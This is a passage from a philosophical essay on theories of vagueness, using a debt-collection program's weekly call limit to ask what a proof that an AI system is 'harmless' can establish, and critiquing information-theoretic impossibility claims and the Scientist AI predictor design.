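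Williamson's best reply is that meaning depends on use too chaotically for anyone's judgments to follow it. This is believable if the relevant use consists of millions of conversations that the engineer never hears. It is less clear for a community of one person, which he doesn't rule out. If that person firmly treats 14 as the largest harmless number, her judgments are part of the use that fixes the cutoff, and they may set it at 14. Williamson could say that the word would then no longer be vague for her. Either way, most of the explanation comes from the claim that nobody can follow how meaning changes with use, and the safety principle adds much less than it first appears to.

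Magidor and Kearns's main objection is that knowledge doesn't require metalinguistic safety, and they support it with cases of knowledge without such safety. We can construct one from a change of street names. A clerk saw yesterday that the bank is on Mill Street. This morning, without her hearing of it, the town council rejected by one vote a proposal to swap the names of Mill Street and Church Street immediately. If one councillor had voted differently, the sentence "The bank is on Mill Street" would have been false, and the clerk would still have accepted it. But surely she knows where the bank is.

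Williamson could question whether the clerk's own words would have changed meaning before she heard about the vote. Or he could reply that the clerk has another way to think about the street, since she remembers what it looks like and could walk there, but the engineer can identify the cutoff for harm only by using the word "harmful" or the corresponding concept. If that is the relevant difference, though, knowledge requires metalinguistic safety only when someone has no independent way to pick out what she is thinking about.

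This raises the question of what we are ignorant of. If "harmless" in fact applies to 14 calls but no more, then calling 14 calls harmless may just be saying that 14 is not greater than 14, which the engineer knows. Dorr asks whether epistemicism therefore implies that we don't know what our own words mean. He also notes that the metalinguistic principle seems to treat believing as a kind of inner assertion that could have had the same form but a different content.

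Williamson discusses a similar puzzle about "furze" and "gorse", which he assumes are exact synonyms for the same shrub. People could easily have used one word slightly more liberally, so that it covered slightly earlier ancestors of the plant, and speakers can't tell that this hasn't happened. "All and only furze is furze" seems definitely true, but "All and only furze is gorse" doesn't, although the two sentences mean the same. He considers the option that "definitely" is partly about the words themselves. That sounds strange in the debt collection case, because an adviser who wonders whether 14 calls harm her client isn't wondering about words. Williamson can answer that we always think about a property in some way or other, and that her way of thinking about harm leaves her ignorant of the facts about harm.

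### Sentences about the words themselves

When a sentence is about language, differences in the world and differences in meaning become hard to separate. Yli-Vakkuri discusses a dilemma that Michael Caie raised for epistemicists. To test whether a sentence is definitely true, we take what it means in each nearby case and ask whether that is true, either in the actual case or in the nearby one. Caie thinks both versions of the test give clearly wrong results.

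Take the truism "'14 calls are harmless' is true if and only if 14 calls are harmless", and a nearby case in which the cutoff is 13. The right-hand side means something false there. If we check the whole sentence against the actual case, the left-hand side is still true, because English speakers actually use the quoted sentence to say something true. One half is true and the other false, so the truism isn't definitely true. That would be awkward for Williamson, whose argument for bivalence relies on such principles.

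If we check the sentence against the nearby case instead, both halves are false and the truism still holds. But consider "Exactly 1,000 letters this year contained the word 'harmful'", and suppose somebody has counted them. This sentence is false in a nearby case with one more such letter, so the test classifies a precise sentence as borderline.

Yli-Vakkuri looks for a more complicated semantics that would avoid such problems, and calls his paper only a start. Williamson recommends refining the explanation rather than abandoning it, just as scientists begin by treating two factors as independent even when they know this isn't strictly true. The dilemma makes no difference to "14 calls are harmless", because one more letter about harm doesn't change the calls or their effects, and both tests give the same answer. But it shows that epistemicists don't yet have a general account of what it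 is to be a borderline case.

### The rest of the borderline area

Wright objects that Williamson's argument explains, at best, why nobody can know where the cutoff is, and that Williamson must also explain why, for many nearby places, nobody can know that the cutoff is *not* there. Suppose that 15, 16 and 17 calls are all harmful, so 17 isn't the smallest harmful number. If margins were only one call wide, somebody could know this, because the harmfulness of 15 calls would leave enough margin for her to know that 16 are harmful, and the harmfulness of 16 would do the same for 17. Wright thinks that Williamson would have to show that anybody who knew such things would know enough to locate the cutoff.

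A wider margin seems to answer this objection. In the table, "16 calls are harmful" is false if the cutoff is at 17, so it isn't safe, and nobody can know it. The same goes for any claim that rules out one of the numbers from 13 to 17 as the smallest harmful number. Williamson doesn't need to show that somebody who could rule out some of these numbers could also work out the exact cutoff.

But the margin has to be as wide as the borderline area. Suppose fully informed speakers can't settle the matter for any number from 8 to 21. Williamson can explain this only if unnoticeable differences in use could move the cutoff as low as 8 and as high as 22. He could say that people are too cautious about 9 or 10 calls and could know that those numbers are harmless. Otherwise he can widen the range of "sufficiently similar" cases until it matches the borderline area. Nobody has an independent way to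 measure that range, so the match is weak evidence for the principle.

Wright also points out that we can't imagine having even a justified belief about where the cutoff is. Margins for error don't directly explain this, since a justified belief needn't be true in the actual case, let alone in every similar one. He suggests a simple explanation: neighbours in a sorites series don't differ significantly by our standards of justification. Anything an adviser could cite to show that 15 calls are harmful would apply almost as well to 14. This is convincing, but if knowledge requires justification, it also explains why nobody knows the cutoff, without any need for margins for error.

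His last example is a set of garden canes, each a sixteenth of an inch longer than the one before, ranging from under 5 feet 6 inches to over 6 feet 6. People can't tell by eye which is the longest cane under 6 feet, but they can find out with a tape measure. So a margin for error shows only that one method can't find the cutoff, and Williamson needs to explain why no other method could. The metalinguistic principle helps him, because measuring the calls or the distress more accurately wouldn't reveal what "harmful" means. Somebody would have to calculate the word's meaning from its use. If meaning depends on use as chaotically as Williamson thinks, people can't do that, but he hasn't argued that no possible investigator could.

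### Vagueness without inexact measurement

The crowd example suggests that a vague judgment is a poor estimate of an exact quantity. Machina and Deutsch (2002), in *Vagueness, ignorance, and margins for error*, argue that this model is at best incomplete, because some forms of vagueness fit a different model instead. They also deny that the epistemic theory can adequately explain why we are ignorant in borderline cases.

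A word with a deliberately incomplete definition is a good test of the model. Wright discusses one of Williamson's inventions, "dommal", which by stipulation applies to all dogs and to nothing that isn't a mammal. If someone asks whether a cat is a dommal, the natural answer is that nobody has decided. We aren't estimating anything badly, and a closer look at the cat wouldn't help. Wright compares this to a hiring committee that agrees to interview Jones, rules out anybody without a PhD, and then adjourns. It would be odd to conclude that Dr Smith, whom the committee hasn't discussed, will not get an interview.

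Williamson accepts that cats are not dommals. This follows from his rule that a statement is false unless something makes it true, and we can work it out without any margin for error. He can therefore say that "dommal" isn't a case of unavoidable ignorance. The reply is consistent, but it leaves him with the implausible verdict about cats. The case also matters for "harmful" if part of that word's vagueness comes from questions that people have never decided. For example, nobody may ever have had to decide whether a week of steady, polite, moderately irritating calls counts as harm. Small shifts in use would then not explain why we can't answer the question.

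Machina and Deutsch add that physics includes a kind of inexactness that nobody can remove and that physicists don't commonly interpret as ignorance. In quantum mechanics, for example, a particle can't have both an exact position and an exact momentum on the usual interpretations. This shows that a question can be permanently unanswerable because it has no answer, but not that the question of where "harmful" begins to apply is like that. Physicists have detailed experimental and mathematical reasons for doubting that the missing values exist, and an epistemicist will say that the reasons in the case of "harmful", such as the argument for bivalence, support the existence of a sharp threshold.

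### Uncertainty about one's own uncertainty

Dai (2026), following a 2026 work by Dorst, argued in a July conference talk that our inability to tell neighbouring cases apart can't explain vagueness by itself, and that a satisfactory account has to appeal to higher-order uncertainty. Dorst's *Higher-Order Uncertainty* (2018) defines this as uncertainty about what opinions you should have.

This differs from ordinary uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a coin toss. Before a fair coin lands, you should be 50% confident that it will come up heads, and you know that 50% is the right level of confidence. A debt adviser who is 50% confident that 14 calls a week are harmful may wonder whether she should be 30% or 80% confident, and hearing another competent adviser disagree could reasonably make her wonder more. She is certain that 40 calls a week are harmful, and also certain that she should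 be certain.

Dai calls an explanation in terms of indiscriminability alone self-undermining. This can happen in the debt collector's case, for example. Small differences in use can lower the cutoff by at most 2 calls, so the largest number that anybody can know to be harmless is 12. If the engineer knew both of these facts, she could add 2 to 12 and conclude that 14 is the largest harmless number, which the margin was supposed to prevent her from knowing. So she must be uncertain about the limits of her own knowledge, the size of the margin, or both.

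According to Dai, the margin principle rests on two assumptions. The first treats just-noticeable differences (the smallest differences between two stimuli that a person can detect) as indiscriminable. Dai thinks this needs restricting. The second is gradualness, which Dai rejects as unnatural and incompatible with empirical data. If the adviser's judgments were gradual, her confidence that the calls are harmless should fall a little with each added call. Real judgments may instead stay steady for several steps and then change abruptly. Dai argues that higher-order uncertainty explains such patterns better, citing psychological studies of discrimination and metacognition (people's awareness of their own thinking).

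Those studies may not apply to the debt collector case. The adviser can count, so she can easily tell 14 calls from 15, and any uncertainty she has is about how to apply the word. Higher-order uncertainty doesn't have to come from the limits of perception, so it is a more promising explanation of her hesitation than a margin for error modelled on eyesight.

An earlier paper, *Vagueness, uncertainty and degrees of clarity* (Égré and Bonnay, 2010), compares Williamson's margin semantics with rival models and also proposes replacing a single margin, in this case with degrees of clarity based on signal detection theory. In that theory, the same stimulus produces a slightly different internal signal each time, and an observer answers "yes" when the signal passes some criterion. A stimulus far above the criterion gets a "yes" almost every time, while one close to it gets mixed answers. For the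 debt collector, 40 calls would be a clearer case of harm than 20, and 20 a clearer case than 15, without an exact point at which clarity begins.

Higher-order uncertainty describes well how it feels to face a borderline case, but it doesn't require a hidden cutoff. Somebody who thinks there is no fact about whether 14 calls are harmful could also be unsure how confident to be. Higher-order uncertainty also doesn't explain why the ignorance can't be removed, since people are often unsure what to make of their evidence and later find out. An epistemicist would still have to show that no further evidence could settle the adviser's doubts, and would probably fall back on the claim that nobody can calculate the word's meaning from its use.

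### Which principle survives

The ordinary principle is plausible for people who estimate a quantity and can't tell close values apart, but it doesn't apply to an engineer with exact phone records. If the clerk knows where the bank is, the metalinguistic principle is too strong as a general condition on knowledge.

A narrower version is easier to defend. Suppose "harmful" has a cutoff, small differences in how people use the word would have moved it, and nobody could have noticed the change or found the cutoff in some other way. Then somebody who correctly judges that 14 calls are harmless is right partly by luck, and it is reasonable to deny that she knows it. An opponent of hidden cutoffs can accept this conditional and still deny that there is a cutoff. Even an epistemicist can't use the narrower version to show that 12 is the largest number anybody can know to be harmless, because that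 figure depends on how far the cutoff could easily have moved, and nobody knows that either.

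## The case that there is no hidden cutoff

Even the narrower margin principle rests on the assumption that "harmful" has a cutoff. Wright thinks that epistemicists have given no good reason to assume this, and that the way people use vague words counts against it.

Suppose one debt adviser judges that 14 calls a week are harmful and another, with the same records, judges that they aren't. Wright thinks that neither need be making a mistake, and that such permissible disagreement is essential to vagueness. If only one verdict were permissible for each number of calls, he argues, the permissible verdict would have to change at some exact number, and "harmful" would be precise. The advisers could agree to call 14 "borderline", but that would only add a third category between harmless and harmful, and they could permissibly disagree about where it begins.

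An epistemicist can accept nearly all of this. She can agree that neither adviser made an ordinary mistake, such as misreading the records, and still hold that one of them is wrong. Wright sees nothing to support that last claim.

Wright also thinks epistemicists have no idea what could make their view true. Anyone taller than a tall person is also tall, so if "tall" expresses an exact property, it is presumably the property of having at least some particular height. Similarly, "harmful" would express the property of receiving at least some particular number of calls. He thinks epistemicists can't even sketch an explanation of what makes that number 15 rather than 14.

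Epistemicists might compare "harmful" to "water". People can intend to drink water without knowing what water is, so perhaps they can talk about harm without knowing where it starts. Wright replies that we use "water" for whatever the stuff turns out to be, and have some idea how to find out what that is. When we ask someone to stand "roughly here", we have no such intention, and no idea how to look for the exact edge of the area.

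Words like "roughly" and "about" cause epistemicists a further problem. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to keep to about ten calls a week. If every meaningful phrase has exact boundaries, the manager has replaced an exact limit he knows, ten, with a wider one he can't know, perhaps 8 to 12, even though it is the limit he intends. Someone who already believes in a hidden cutoff for "harmful" may accept this too, but it is harder to believe, because the manager said "about" to avoid setting an exact limit.

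### Many acceptable cutoffs, or degrees of harm

Supervaluationists replace the single cutoff with a range of acceptable ones. They think people have never decided exactly what "harmful" means, and they count a sentence as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word exact. Suppose the acceptable cutoffs are the five the epistemicist used to explain our ignorance, from 13 to 17. "12 calls are harmless" is true on all five, so it is true. "14 calls are harmless" is true on only three, so it is neither true nor false. Oddly, "There is a smallest harmful number" is true on all five, although no number is the smallest harmful one on all five. The *Routledge Companion* chapter notes that supervaluationists still have to persuade people to accept this.

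Degree theorists replace the cutoff with a gradual change in truth, giving each sentence a degree of truth between 0 and 1. "8 calls are harmful" might have degree 0, with each added call raising the degree by 0.1 until it reaches 1 at 18 calls. "14 calls are harmful" then has degree 0.6. Under the usual rules, the negation of a sentence gets 1 minus its degree, and "A and B" gets the lower of the two degrees. So "14 calls are not harmful" has degree 0.4, and so does "14 calls are harmful and not harmful".

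Both theories reject bivalence, but *How to Resist Epistemicism* (MacFarlane 2019) points out that both still have hidden boundaries. If the acceptable cutoffs start at 13, then 12 is the largest number that is truly harmless. On the degree theory, 9 is the first number that is harmful to any degree. Nobody can know where either boundary lies. MacFarlane thinks people find epistemicism incredible because of its hidden boundaries, so there is little point in giving up bivalence if those boundaries remain.

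### What speakers can share

MacFarlane's own argument starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that a speaker who means something by an utterance intends her hearers to recognise what she means. They therefore need some shared way to identify what she is asserting.

This alone doesn't refute epistemicism. We can understand the claim that one skyscraper is taller than another without knowing the height of either. Similarly, we might understand "George is tall" to mean that his height passes the cutoff for tallness, wherever that is.

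The trouble is that people use such words flexibly. MacFarlane imagines a group of apples on a table, with diameters from 52 to 92 mm. A speaker can ask for "the large apple", meaning the 92 mm one, or for "a few of the large apples", counting those of 83 to 85 mm as well. Both requests use "large" correctly, although the apples are the same. If there is a cutoff, it must vary with the speaker's purposes, and her hearers need some way to identify the one that applies. They can't identify it as the one she has in mind, because she rarely has one in mind. Nor can they identify it as "the cutoff for this conversation", which doesn't tell them where it is. Similarly, someone who says "That's a nice one" without giving any clue to what she is pointing at hasn't communicated anything, even though her hearers know that she means the thing she is pointing at.

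MacFarlane concludes that conversations don't have hidden cutoffs. Speakers share partial plans for using a word, and they narrow these plans as they talk. Suppose two advisers know that a client received 13, 14 or 15 calls last week, and haven't decided whether a week counts as harmful starting at 13, 14 or 15 calls. That makes nine combinations of a call count and a cutoff. If they agree that her week was harmful, they rule out 13 calls with a cutoff of 14 or 15, and 14 calls with a cutoff of 15. The six remaining combinations still include every call count and every cutoff. If the records then show 14 calls, only the cutoffs of 13 and 14 remain, so the advisers are now committed to counting 14 calls as harmful. They reached this commitment by learning how many calls she received, without discovering anything about where harm begins.

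He supports this with the way people talk. If we know the exact size of a middling apple, it is odd to say "It might be large" but natural to say "We could count it as large." If we compare the apple with a baseball whose size we don't know, it is natural to say "It might be larger than the baseball" but odd to say "We could count it as larger than the baseball."

The test gives a less clear result for "harmful". An adviser who knows exactly how the calls affect her client could still naturally say, "I can't tell whether this is harming her." And a lender can't make 14 calls harmless by choosing to call them harmless. MacFarlane might reply that people can discover which of two weeks is worse but have to decide how bad a week must be to count as harmful. He says something similar about "good". In his view, even someone who thinks there are facts about what is better than what still has to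 explain where "good" begins, and should treat that cutoff as a matter for decision.

MacFarlane also thinks his view is compatible with classical logic, and even with one version of bivalence, so epistemicists couldn't claim these as advantages over it. We could then accept that 14 calls either are or are not harmful without believing there is a hidden fact about which. But he leaves the detailed account of how sentences get their meanings on this view for later work.

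### Harm as a moral word

Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, also begins with an apple, a Kidd's Orange Red. People worry about whether a borderline act is permissible, but not about whether the apple is really red. She argues that theories designed for "red" and "bald" can't explain moral vagueness.

Her argument assumes a robust moral realism, on which moral truths are necessary and don't depend on how anyone thinks or talks. She concludes that if this is right and some moral cases are borderline, the vagueness is in the world and would remain even for people who knew everything and spoke a perfect language.

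Schoenfield reaches this conclusion by elimination. Suppose first that small differences in how people use "permissible" would change what it refers to. Schoenfield imagines a couple agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days is permissible. A linguistic anthropologist gives them survey data on how their community uses the word. The couple, who are experts in the philosophy of language, work through the data and conclude that the abortion is permissible. Schoenfield thinks a realist can't accept that this settles their moral question. If she is right, the realist can't accept Williamson's explanation of our ignorance either, because it relies on this kind of shift in meaning. The usual forms of supervaluationism rely on it too.

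Now suppose that small differences in use wouldn't change what "permissible" refers to. Something else must then keep its meaning fixed. Perhaps one property stands out in nature, or best fits the role the word plays in practical reasoning. If so, the word refers to that property and there is no indecision about its meaning. If several properties fit equally well, and no amount of agreement among speakers would narrow them down, the indecision comes from morality itself.

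Sorensen argues that we can't know borderline truths because nothing makes them true, an explanation that doesn't rely on shifts in meaning. But Schoenfield replies that realists never thought we knew moral truths through causal contact with what makes them true, so the absence of anything making them true wouldn't explain our ignorance.

Schoenfield doesn't defend worldly vagueness itself. She accepts that someone who finds it unbelievable could instead give up moral realism or deny that morality is vague.

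An epistemicist could also reply that the moral cutoff is exact and doesn't shift with how people use the word "permissible", and that we can't find it because our moral judgment is too coarse. Suppose it is permissible to phone the debtor 14 times a week but not 15. An engineer who weighs the considerations and approves 14 calls would probably have approved 15 in the same way, and would then have been wrong. So she is right about 14 partly by luck, even though "permissible" couldn't easily have meant something different. Schoenfield allows that realists can believe in plain ignorance of this sort, but she says it isn't vagueness, just as our ignorance of the number of stars isn't. That is a fair objection to the reply as a theory of vagueness, but the engineer would still face an exact line that she couldn't find.

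Schoenfield mainly discusses "permissible", and "harmful" may be only partly moral. When we say that calls harm someone, we are partly describing what they do to her sleep, work and peace of mind. We are also saying that these effects are bad enough to matter, which is closer to a moral judgment. Schoenfield's argument applies only to the moral part. How much lost sleep we call "harm" may well depend on how people use the word, and the anthropologist's surveys could help with that. But a lender couldn't learn from them whether it is permissible to cause that much lost sleep. So even if use gives "harmful" an exact cutoff at 15 calls, the lender still has to ask whether 14 calls are acceptable.

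### Do people treat vague words as having unknown cutoffs?

Psychologists and philosophers have tested how ordinary speakers handle borderline cases. In *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates* (1999), Bonini, Osherson, Williamson and colleagues defended a psychological version of the ignorance theory. They asked some Italian students for the smallest height that makes it true to call a man "tall", and others for the greatest height that makes it false. They asked similar questions about other words, such as "old" for a man and "long" for a film. For comparison, they asked different students about averages, which have an exact value that most people don't know. One group gave the smallest height that makes a man at least average among 30-year-old Italians, and another gave the greatest height that leaves him below average.

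| | Mean smallest value for which it applies | Mean greatest value for which it doesn't | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall man | 179.55 cm | 164.13 cm | 15.42 cm |
| At least average height | 171.48 cm | 150.49 cm | 20.99 cm |
| Old man | 76.59 years | 62.27 years | 14.32 years |
| At least average age | 55.67 years | 35.79 years | 19.88 years |
| Long film | 165.16 min | 121.96 min | 43.20 min |
| At least average length | 131.07 min | 83.67 min | 47.40 min |

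The vague words and the averages both produced gaps. Bonini and colleagues explained the gaps by saying that people would rather withhold a word than misapply it, so they stay well away from a boundary when they don't know where it is. They concluded that people treat "tall" as though it, too, had an unknown boundary.

In *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach found a flaw in the questions. The students were supposed to give the smallest height, but they had to do so by completing the sentence "A man is tall if his height is at least ... centimetres". Somebody who thinks tallness starts at 170 cm can truthfully write 180, or even 500. When they gave the original wording to Canadian students, they again found gaps for "tall", "old" and "long". When they asked only for the smallest or greatest value, the gaps disappeared. For "tall", the order even reversed. The mean smallest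 height for calling a man tall was 166.88 cm, and the mean greatest height for denying it was 173.53 cm.

They don't count this result against epistemicism, because they think no experiment of this kind can decide between the theories. Both versions ask for an exact boundary, which assumes that there is one. Some students left the question blank or complained that it was absurd. Similar answers about "tall" and "average height" might only show that people also treat "average height" as vague.

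Later experiments asked people to judge particular cases instead of drawing a boundary. For *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib and Pelletier showed 76 people a picture of five men of different heights and asked them to mark sentences about each man "true", "false" or "can't tell". For the middle man, who was 5 feet 11 inches, 44.7% marked "tall and not tall" as true and 40.8% marked it false, while 53.9% agreed that he was "neither tall nor not tall". Only 9.2% chose "can't tell" for the plain statement that he was tall, which is surprising if people think borderline cases have answers they don't know.

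Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, found something similar with 149 students and seven pictures of a circle at different distances from a square. Each student rated one sentence, such as "The circle both is and isn't near the square", from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree) for every picture. About half (76) agreed most somewhere in the middle of the series and less towards both ends. Only 14 gave every picture the lowest rating, as someone who thought contradictions are never even slightly true would. Most students gave at least one picture a 6 or a 7, which is more agreement than we would expect if a contradiction is at most half true, as the usual degree theories imply.

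These results fit a remark in Dorr's *Vagueness Without Ignorance*. We are reluctant to answer "yes" or "no" when someone asks whether a glass that is two-thirds full is pretty full. We are also reluctant to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, but that is because we don't know. Dorr finds it natural to say that somebody who knew all the relevant facts about the glass would be just as reluctant to answer.

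But none of this shows that there is no cutoff. Someone who says a man is "tall and not tall" may only mean that he is in between. Alxatib and Pelletier themselves suggest that people look for a sensible reading of the sentence, such as that he is tall on some ways of making the word exact and not on others. Ordinary speakers could also be wrong about whether there is a cutoff. Williamson thinks use fixes meaning, so he can't ignore the data altogether, but he also thinks speakers can't work out what their use has fixed. The experiments weaken the claim that ordinary people already think of vagueness as ignorance. But they tested words like "tall" and "near", and people may be readier to believe in an unknown fact when the question is whether someone is being harmed.

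### Drawing a line in order to act

The philosopher Matthew Mosdell takes a position between the two sides. He holds that practical reasoning can require us to treat a vague word as exact. The debt collector's program may be an example. After 13 calls it must either dial again or stop, so if the engineer wants it to stop before the calls become harmful, she has to give it a number.

An opponent of hidden cutoffs can accept this, because the need to act doesn't show that the number was there before she chose it. It also doesn't determine which number she should choose, since the program would run with a limit of either 9 or 13.

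If there is no hidden cutoff, an engineer who sets a limit in the borderline area isn't guessing where harm begins. A colleague who prefers 10 calls and one who prefers 13 can disagree without either being wrong. A limit of 40 would still be a mistake, because 40 calls are plainly harmful whatever anyone decides.

A choice within the borderline area can still be reasonable or unreasonable. If the engineer picks 13 because she has weighed the distress of the extra calls against the chance of reaching people who want to settle their debts, she has a reason she could give a debtor. If she picks 13 because it brings in the most money, a debtor can object that nobody considered debtors' interests, without claiming that the true cutoff is lower. In MacFarlane's account, hearers can likewise refuse to go along with a speaker who calls only one apple large. A lender that sets its own limit decides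 how its program behaves, but it can't oblige debtors or courts to agree that 13 calls are harmless.

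## What a proof of harmlessness establishes if the cutoff is unknowable

An engineer who says she has verified that a debt-collection program is harmless is claiming both that the program never places more than some number of calls a week, say 14, and that 14 or fewer calls a week are harmless. She can prove the first claim from the program's code and the assumptions in her world model, but she can't prove the second that way, because it connects an exact condition with the vague word "harmless".

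The theories of vagueness agree about the first claim and disagree about the second. The table applies three of them to several weekly limits, using the same numbers as before. The epistemicist and the supervaluationist both consider cutoffs from 13 to 17, and for the epistemicist the actual cutoff is 15. For the degree theorist, the degree of harm rises from 0 at 8 calls to 1 at 18.

| Weekly limit | Epistemicist: "weeks within the limit are harmless" | Supervaluationist | Degree of truth |
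|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | true, and knowable | true | 1 |
| 12 | true, and knowable | true | 0.6 |
| 14 | true, but nobody can know it | neither true nor false | 0.4 |
| 16 | false, but nobody can know it | neither true nor false | 0.2 |
| 20 | false, and knowably so | false | 0 |

On Wright's view, one engineer may accept the second claim for a limit of 14 and another may reject it without either being mistaken. MacFarlane would probably treat the claim as a proposal to count such weeks as harmless, which a debtor could turn down.

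### Being right without knowing it

A formal condition exactly matches "harmful" if it holds of all the harmful numbers of calls and no others. In the example, "more than 14 calls a week" does this. An engineer who chose 14 at random would have a complete and correct specification of harm for this debtor. Her proof would be sound in the logician's sense, with true premises and valid steps. She still wouldn't know that her program is harmless, because she wouldn't know one of the premises.

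Only the epistemicist has to say this. For the supervaluationist, no condition of the form "more than *n* calls" matches "harmful" on all five acceptable cutoffs. For the degree theorist, the best candidates are "more than 12 calls" and "more than 13 calls", and each matches only to degree 0.5.

The engineer doesn't need her specification to match the cutoff exactly if she only wants the program to do no harm. "Weeks of 10 calls or fewer are harmless" is true wherever the cutoff falls between 13 and 17, so our ignorance of the cutoff doesn't stop her from knowing that those weeks are harmless. She may know that her specification errs only on the safe side, though she can't know by how much.

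But she can't know that a limit is harmless if it is exactly right. Suppose the cutoff could easily have been one call lower. If she knows her limit is harmless, it must be harmless even with that lower cutoff, so the program could actually have placed at least one more call without doing harm. Any limit she can know to be harmless is therefore a little too strict. She may also know it is harmless without knowing that she knows, because she can't tell how far the cutoff could have moved.

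### Young's impossibility argument

In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) claims to prove that nobody can specify harm completely. If that is right, the engineer with the lucky limit of 14 can't exist.

The argument uses two quantities from information theory. Let *O* be the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless, and let *I* be the information in the specification. The entropy H(*O*) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone would be about a case's label before learning anything about the case. The mutual information I(*O*;*I*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem, whose proof Young sketches, is that I(*O*;*I*) < H(*O*), so some uncertainty always remains.

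1. The true classification is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks.
2. A perfect specification would have I(*O*;*I*) = H(*O*), and the specification would then fully determine the true classification.
3. These contradict each other, so I(*O*;*I*) must be smaller than H(*O*).

We can test this on the debt collector by picking a number of calls from 0 to 40 at random. Fifteen of the 41 numbers are harmless and 26 are harmful, so H(*O*) is about 0.95 bits. A specification that forbids more than 14 calls labels every number correctly. Its label leaves no uncertainty about whether a number is harmful, so the mutual information is also 0.95 bits and the strict inequality is false. We assumed that the cutoff is 15, but a theorem that no specification can match the truth has to rule out the possibility that one matches the cutoff in this way.

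The first step fails because a standard can be external to a specification and still match it. The CFPB set its seven-call limit without consulting any particular lender's program, and a lender can copy the number exactly. A specification of this kind only needs to show which side of the limit each number of calls falls on. Young compares a specification to a map, which can't contain everything about the territory, but a map that only had to show which side of a river each town is on could get every town right.

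The paper also argues that because people mean different things by "harm", the true classification has some entropy, and therefore there is a gap between it and any specification. But entropy alone doesn't create a gap. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an accurate record of the toss captures all of it. When Young explains how to test the theorem, the inequality becomes I(*O*;*I*) ≤ H(*O*), which holds for any two variables and allows a perfect match.

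A better version of the argument would be about our uncertainty over where the cutoff is. Suppose the engineer thinks the five cutoffs from 13 to 17 are equally likely. Her uncertainty then has an entropy of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and choosing a limit of 14 at random doesn't reduce it. The gap is real, but the limit still has a one-in-five chance of being exactly right. This version shows only that she doesn't know whether her specification is complete, which an epistemicist already believes. It doesn't support Young's claim, because the paper attributes the gap to external reference, not to the limits of our knowledge.

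Young also proposes dividing I(*O*;*I*) by H(*O*) to get a "safety-capability ratio", and treats a system with a lower ratio as more dangerous. In the debt collector's case, a limit of 7 has a ratio of about 0.37 because it forbids many harmless weeks. A limit of 15 has a ratio of about 0.86, although it permits a harmful week and the limit of 7 doesn't. A specification that permitted only the harmful weeks would have a perfect ratio of 1, since its labels would still identify every harmful week. The ratio doesn't distinguish between permitting harmful weeks and forbidding harmless ones, which is the difference that matters most to a debtor.

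*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses information theory to give a lower bound on how much information a safe reward function (a formula that scores outcomes) must carry about the true one. The bound assumes, among other things, that the true values of different outcomes are statistically independent. Under these assumptions, a safe reward function may be extremely hard to find, but the result does not rule out that one exists.

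### What labellers' disagreement measures

Young suggests estimating H(*O*) from how much people disagree when they label cases. In an invented example, people label 1,000 medical triage scenarios and the entropy is 0.8 bits, roughly what a three-to-one split would give. A system's predictions capture only 0.4 bits, so it falls short of perfect alignment by the remaining 0.4 bits.

This treats disagreement among people as uncertainty about the truth. Suppose half of a panel labels 14 calls harmful and the other half labels them harmless. Their answers have an entropy of one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. But if 14 calls are harmless, as the epistemicist in our example believes, the truth has zero entropy. A panel could also agree that 15 calls are harmless, and its answers would have zero entropy even though the label is false. On Wright's view, both halves of the divided panel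 may be free of error, so there may be no truth for them to be uncertain about.

People also disagree because "harmful" is ambiguous. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) notes that it can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and that the boundary stays unclear even after someone picks one of these. Young's "semantic entropy" mainly measures the ambiguity, since it is the entropy of a distribution over meanings such as physical injury, emotional distress and economic damage. If everyone agreed to count only emotional distress, this entropy would fall to zero, but 14 calls would still be a borderline case.

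The same problem arises in automated labelling. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) covers rating tasks, including those for toxic language and threats to physical safety, in which an item can have several correct ratings depending on how the rater reads the instructions. In the experiments in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models disagreed with people mostly about texts on which people also disagreed with each other, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from unclear texts or instructions.

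*Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a study of whether language models can tell which properties an automated verifier can check, claims that "there is no fact of the matter" where reasonable annotators would disagree. An epistemicist would reject that inference, because annotators would also disagree about a borderline case that had a hidden answer.

### A true-or-false variable for every statement

Scientist AI, a recently proposed design for safe AI, has to deal with such statements directly. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates how probable statements are given a fixed body of evidence. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, and Bengio and colleagues argue that this makes it unlikely to develop goals of its own. A Guardrail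 uses the Predictor's estimates to block risky outputs.

The Predictor has a true-or-false variable for every valid statement. A statement is valid if it asserts a property of the world that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Red is the best color" is invalid, but saying whose preference it is can make it valid, as in "Yoshua prefers the color red over others".

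If epistemicism is right, "14 calls a week are harmful" passes this test because it is either true or false (in our example, false). For a supervaluationist, it fails, but "40 calls a week are harmful" passes. Someone would then have to sort the valid statements from the invalid ones, and the first number of calls to fail the test would be as hard to find as the cutoff for harm. Even the rain example could fail, since a few drops of drizzle might be a borderline case of rain. If a possible borderline case were enough to disqualify a statement, few ordinary statements would pass.

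Bengio and colleagues handle contested claims by recording who asserted them. The training data would record that a debt adviser said that 14 calls are harmful, and everyone can agree that she either said it or didn't. They add that their argument for the Predictor's accuracy covers only claims with determinate truth values. But they don't want the Predictor merely to imitate what people say, so when a query involves somebody's assertion, the system must also consider a variable for whether the assertion is true. The adviser's remark therefore still gives "14 calls are harmful" a true-or-false variable.

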